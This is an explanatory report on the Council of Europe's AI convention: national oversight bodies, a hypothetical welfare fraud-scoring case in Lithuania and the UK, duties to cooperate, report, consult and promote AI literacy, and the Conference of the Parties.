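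In Ukraine, the parliamentary human rights commissioner is an obvious candidate because the office is both the national human rights institution and the data protection supervisor. The Ministry of Digital Transformation leads AI policy, and its 2024 white paper put voluntary tools for business ahead of binding law. If the ministry were also the overseer, it would be checking a policy it wrote and promotes.

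A Canadian bill would have let a minister appoint one of the ministry's own officials as AI and Data Commissioner, but it lapsed in January 2025. The federal Privacy Commissioner is more independent but, under the law in 2025, could only make recommendations to government departments. Canada could combine that office with the Treasury Board's internal checks, although neither was set up to oversee the whole treaty.

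### A fraud-scoring system in Lithuania and the United Kingdom

Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI system to score claimants for fraud risk, then suspends payments to anyone above a certain score. One claimant loses a month's income and suspects the system is wrong.

In Lithuania, the convention would apply only through the EU. The claimant could appeal against the suspension and complain to two regulators about the system. Anyone may complain under Article 85 of the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, which in Lithuania is the Communications Regulatory Authority. It must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the claimant to a decision. The data protection authority has a firmer duty under the GDPR to investigate and report the outcome.

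The data protection authority could get records directly from the agency. Once the high-risk rules apply, the communications regulator could examine the documentation and training data, and a Lithuanian body on the Article 77 list could get the same documentation through the regulator. The claimant could also ask the agency to explain the system's role in the decision.

Both regulators could stop the system, but on different grounds. The data protection authority can ban unlawful processing of personal data. The communications regulator can require correction or withdrawal under the AI Act, but its case will be much stronger after December 2027, when new requirements apply. A system already on the market may be exempt from those requirements as long as its design stays the same. However, the original 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.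 Until the new requirements apply, the data protection authority is the claimant's best option outside the courts.

In the United Kingdom, the claimant could ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, which can restore the payment but does not supervise the system. A complaint about personal data would go to the Information Commissioner's Office, which a 2025 law is turning into an Information Commission. A complaint about poor administration would go to the parliamentary ombudsman, normally through a member of parliament. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate if the scores seemed to disadvantage a protected group.

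All three bodies can demand documents within their own fields. Only the data protection regulator could order the agency to stop using the data, while the ombudsman could recommend changes and the equality commission could seek a court order. The claimant could also ask a court to review whether the system was lawful. In February 2020, for example, a Dutch court found that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life.

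The UK has no equivalent of the market surveillance authority, so no body has the specific job of testing whether the system works as its supplier claims. But the data protection regulator could halt the system today. In Lithuania, the AI Act alone does not guarantee that a regulator could do this before the high-risk rules apply.

### Cooperation "where practicable"

In both countries, one faulty system could lead to separate complaints to several bodies, each of which would have only part of the evidence. Article 26 addresses this problem. Under Article 26(3), a Party with more than one oversight mechanism "shall take measures, where practicable, to facilitate effective cooperation among them". If the mechanisms are different from the country's existing human rights structures, Article 26(4) requires the Party to take measures, again "where practicable", to promote cooperation between the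 two.

The duty to cooperate could be large. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, warns that such a decentralised approach may fragment regulation. Its figure is hard to reconcile with the slow designation of authorities unless it includes the many existing product inspectorates.

"Where practicable" weakens both paragraphs because the Party itself judges what is practicable. A government could cite confidentiality rules, incompatible computer systems or a lack of staff. But "shall take measures" is still binding, so a state would need a real obstacle to justify inaction. Paragraph 144 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report leaves out the qualifier and describes a requirement to promote "effective communication and co-operation". That supports a narrow reading of the exception, although the treaty's wording prevails.

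Neither paragraph specifies what cooperation should involve. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's central AI contact office, which collects and publishes the authorities' contact details and handles information from the AI Office and other counterparts. An arrangement like this might satisfy Article 26(3), but a contact list would not oblige a regulator to pass the claimant's complaint to the equality body or share the training data.

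Article 77 of the AI Act is much firmer. In the Osborne Clarke text, the amended article requires market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights bodies to "cooperate closely", give each other the assistance they need and exchange information where necessary. A state outside the EU could put the same duties into its own law and also require any body that receives a complaint to forward it to the one that can act.

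## What must states do with one another and with the public?

The convention obliges Parties to cooperate, report, consult the public and promote digital literacy, but its wording mostly lets each government decide how much to do. Only the reporting duty has a deadline. No independent experts check what a Party has done, so international follow-up depends on other governments.

### How firm each duty is

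The table ranks the duties from firmest to weakest by the convention's wording. The examples of breaches are judgements, because the Conference of the Parties does not yet exist to interpret these articles.

| Duty | Wording | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, Article 24(1) | "shall provide a report" within two years | Sending no report by the deadline |
| Cooperation, Article 25(1) | "shall co-operate" | Refusing to work with the other Parties at all |
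| Digital literacy, Article 20 | "shall encourage and promote" | Having no programme, or ignoring a whole section of the population |
| Information exchange, Article 25(2) | "shall, as appropriate, exchange" | Withholding plainly important information without a reason |
| Public consultation, Article 19 | "shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate" | Making no effort to have important questions discussed |
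| Joint prevention of risks, Article 25(3) | "are encouraged" | Nothing, because this is not an obligation |

Article 25(1) requires Parties to cooperate, without qualification, but it names no particular act, so a Party that answered an occasional request could claim to have cooperated. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report goes well beyond the article, describing a duty on Parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance". Article 25(2) is worded less firmly, but it does name something to do.

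Article 25(1) also encourages Parties to help other states follow the convention and join it. According to the commentary, this help need not be financial.

### What information Parties should share

Article 25(2) covers information about aspects of AI that may have "significant positive or negative effects" on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes benefits, such as a translation tool that helps asylum seekers follow their court hearings. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report also includes measures a Party has taken against risks, so a government might share an audit method as well as news of a failure.

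A Party has to share information only if the information is "relevant and useful", its potential effects are significant and the exchange is "appropriate". The Party that holds the information judges these conditions itself, and the other Parties may never learn what it withheld.

The duty to share information extends even to research that the convention otherwise excludes. If a university laboratory found that its unreleased voice model could imitate politicians well enough to fool their own staff, its government should consider warning the other Parties. The duty would not cover a military laboratory's finding, because the exclusion of national defence has no such exception.

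Article 25 also covers risks from private companies, whatever a state has put in its private-actor declaration, because the declaration concerns other chapters. Ukraine would owe the other Parties the same information as Norway would. But the duty binds governments, which can only pass on what they know, and Article 25 does not require companies to tell them anything. National law has to require companies to report, or a government might first learn of a problem from the press. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days.

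Suppose the United Kingdom and the EU are both Parties, and the British data protection regulator finds that the fraud-scoring system from the previous section wrongly flags single parents. If a Lithuanian agency uses the same product, the UK should tell the EU, which is the Party in this case. But the convention does not specify who in London should send the warning, who in Brussels should receive it, or how soon it should reach the Lithuanian regulator.

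It also sets no threshold for an incident, so British officials would have to decide whether a warning required ten wrongly suspended claimants or ten thousand. It has no confidentiality rules for trade secrets or personal data that one Party sends to another. A cautious official could reasonably send a vague summary, or nothing.

### The cybercrime network as a comparison

The Council of Europe's earlier Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) sets much more exact cooperation rules than the AI convention does. Article 35 requires each Party to designate a contact point, available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to provide immediate help with investigations, including technical advice, preserving data and searching for suspects. Each Party must also make trained and equipped staff available.

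Other articles require a state that preserves computer data at another's request to keep it available for at least 60 days, so that the other has time to prepare a formal request. They also let a state volunteer information to another and ask that it stay confidential. The AI convention's drafters knew this treaty, but their commentary cites it only as a precedent for the clause on federal states.

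Some of the difference is justified. Electronic evidence can disappear within hours, while a biased welfare system may do its damage over years, so a government does not need staff on call overnight to report it. But some AI risks move quickly, such as a cloned voice that tells voters the wrong polling date. Even for slow problems, a list of contact points and a basic confidentiality rule would take little effort. The Conference of the Parties could recommend both, since one of its tasks is to help states exchange information.

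### The Conference of the Parties

The Conference's job is to advance the treaty's implementation and modernisation, according to the Council of Europe's *The Conference of the Parties*. The Parties' tasks under Article 23 include identifying problems, recommending interpretations, considering amendments and examining the effects of declarations. They could therefore ask Ukraine what its "other appropriate measures" for private companies are, but they could not compel a satisfactory answer, because the Conference's recommendations are not binding.

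Under the convention, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference "whenever necessary" rather than on a fixed schedule, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Explanatory Report appears to allow a meeting only after such a request, but the convention's text prevails.

The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. Any Party could therefore delay the rules by maintaining an objection. The Parties are likely to disagree about how many votes the EU should have. According to the EU's ratification proposal, as published by EU Monitor, the Union will seek 27 votes, one for each member state, and the Commission would cast them after coordinating with those states. If the first five Parties were the EU and four states outside it, the EU would have 27 of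 the 31 votes, and the other four would have good reason to ask for safeguards before agreeing to the rules.

If the convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the rules would be due by 1 April 2028. The first Parties would have two years to report, until 1 April 2029. Article 24 sets no interval for later reports.

A Party's report under Article 24 must describe what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private actors. The article does not expressly require the report to name the national oversight body or assess its independence, nor does it require publication. But the Conference decides on the report's format, so it could ask for all three. The drafters strongly encouraged Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified the convention to share information about their measures.

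If two Parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They may take the dispute to the Conference if both consent, but it can only advise them. The convention does not require them to go to court or arbitration. The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its basic values, but there is no comparable penalty for breaching the AI convention itself.

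Individuals cannot complain to the Conference. A claimant in the United Kingdom who had exhausted national remedies could still apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court would decide whether the UK had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, not whether it had complied with the AI convention.

### Review by governments or by independent experts

The Council of Europe's 2011 Istanbul Convention, on violence against women and domestic violence, has a stronger oversight system than the AI convention. It relies on GREVIO, a group of 10 to 15 experts. The Parties elect the members, who serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives.

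GREVIO sends each Party a questionnaire and can take evidence from non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions. If that leaves gaps, it can visit the country. It then publishes its report with any comments from the government. GREVIO does not decide individual complaints either, and governments still have a role through a committee of the Parties, which can adopt recommendations based on the report. The main difference is who establishes the facts, since the starting point under the AI convention is the government's own account of its work.

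Review by governments has some advantages. Officials who have bought or regulated similar AI systems can ask practical questions, and a government may take advice more readily from states that have accepted the same duties. Such review may also make joining the treaty easier for countries outside Europe that would not want European experts to inspect them. The peer pressure that PACE hoped for has some precedent, since the committee of Parties to the Budapest Convention has assessed how its members apply particular articles, starting with those on preserving data.

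But governments have reasons to avoid criticising one another. Many of them use AI in welfare, policing and migration, and a minister who criticises a neighbour's system invites questions about their own. Diplomats may also keep quiet about a state's use of AI in return for its support on another subject. Without visits or independent evidence, the Conference might not notice if an oversight body that a Party had described on paper had no staff.

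The case against is stronger as long as governments are the only source of information, but the Conference could partly correct this without amending the treaty. Article 23 allows it to hold public hearings, cooperate with outside organisations, and propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to bring in experts. If its rules let national oversight bodies and civil society groups submit their own reports, governments could compare these with the official reports.

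Access for such groups could be contentious. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records a dispute in the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which took over from the committee that negotiated the convention. In April 2026, CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, including ENNHRI and Equinet. But Türkiye objected to another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The Netherlands had the matter reopened, and the committee postponed its decision until June. The Conference will have separate rules and could avoid similar delays by not letting one state block an applicant.

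### Public consultation

Article 19 does not require a government to follow the views it receives in a consultation. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets each Party decide the topics, frequency and methods of its consultations.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report suggests methods that range from questionnaires to citizen juries:

- surveys, questionnaires and focus groups
- public workshops and hearings
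- citizen juries and deliberative polling, in which people give their opinions after studying and discussing a subject
- expert panels and consultative committees
- national and international conferences

The drafters wanted discussion to reach the general public, academics, industry, civil society and national human rights institutions, and to cover questions from the early stages of design. They also considered consultation important when a state is thinking about banning or suspending a use of AI. The commentary suggests, but does not require, that governments then tell participants how they used the results. A web form open for comments for a few weeks could meet the article's wording, but a citizen jury would give people more chance to examine the evidence.

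No consultation held before the convention enters into force can count as compliance with Article 19, but some come close to its aims. Switzerland's planned consultation on its draft law is linked to the convention, although such consultations are a normal part of Swiss lawmaking. Canada had already signed the convention when it held a month-long public consultation in October 2025, but that consultation was for a new national AI strategy rather than for the treaty.

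### Digital literacy and expert training

Article 20 covers general digital literacy and expert skills. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report mentions particular benefits for vulnerable or underrepresented groups, including children, elderly people and indigenous peoples. It suggests training on topics such as the limits of different AI models, how users interpret a system's output, and the experience of communities that AI harms disproportionately.

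The same commentary lists examples of people and bodies that need expert training:

- judges
- national supervisory authorities and data protection authorities
- equality bodies, human rights bodies and ombuds institutions
- consumer protection authorities
- providers and users of AI systems

Many of these could serve as oversight bodies, so Article 20 supports the requirement of expertise in Article 26. A state that gave the job to its equality body could make progress on both articles by training the body's staff to read a technical risk assessment. But Article 20 doesn't set a budget or a minimum number of trained people. A public awareness campaign might satisfy its first half while leaving the equality body as dependent on the software supplier as before.

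The Council of Europe has begun to offer some of this training through HUDERIA, its method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first analyse a system's context and risks, then consult the people it may affect. They assess how severe and likely the harms are, plan how to reduce them, and repeat the work as the system changes.

The committee that negotiated the convention also adopted HUDERIA, in November 2024, as a way to carry out the risk assessments that Article 16 requires. HUDERIA is not binding, and Parties may use another method. CDNET is now adding practical guidance. According to the Council of Europe's news page, in October 2026 it adopted components on consulting stakeholders and on who is responsible for what in an AI project. Work had also begun at the April meeting on guidelines for public procurement, which could help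 a welfare agency demand the right documents before it buys a system.

In September 2026, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development held a HUDERIA academy for health in Paris, with support from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The 30 participants included policy makers and health professionals. In November, local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended an academy on using AI in municipalities. The Council of Europe also presented the HUDERIA method to data protection authorities from central and eastern Europe at a meeting in Croatia.

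These courses match the second half of Article 20, but an international organisation provides them, so a Party would still have to promote such skills at home. The courses are large enough to test materials and prepare future trainers, but not to train all of a country's inspectors and judges.

In September 2026, the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation that calls on the 46 member states to promote AI literacy throughout education and society, and to train public officials and teachers. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026) summarises its model, which combines an understanding of how AI works, practical use, and a "human" dimension. The human dimension takes priority and covers AI's effects on rights, democracy and people's ability to make their own choices.

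Some of the recommendation's 22 principles are directly relevant to oversight, such as the one that people must be able to contest AI-related decisions. Another principle describes AI as unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans. That claim is contested and could soon be outdated, especially as governments have up to five years to review how they have implemented the recommendation.

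The recommendation is only partly linked to the convention. In its announcement, the Council of Europe says that the text "gives concrete effect to Article 20". The Council of Europe's *The Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU) approves a landmark framework* (2026), published in March, describes the draft more modestly, as complementing the convention and building on the organisation's education strategy. The second description is more accurate, because the education committee prepared the recommendation and it is addressed to all member states, including those that have not signed the convention, but not to signatories outside the organisation, such as Canada and Japan. The recommendation is also not binding.

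### The agreement with Microsoft

In October 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced a framework agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) reports that the two signed it in Strasbourg. The agreement's aims are almost the same as the convention's, and Article 25(3) of the convention encourages Parties to involve "relevant stakeholders" in preventing harm.

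Article 25 concerns cooperation among Parties, so it does not cover the Council of Europe's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft cannot become a Party, and the Council of Europe signed for itself, not for the states that may join the treaty. Their cooperation also predates the convention. In 2017, Microsoft was among the technology companies that exchanged letters with the organisation on working together. The company could contribute technical knowledge that many governments lack, but it also sells AI systems to public authorities, so national oversight bodies would still need their own expertise to judge its products.
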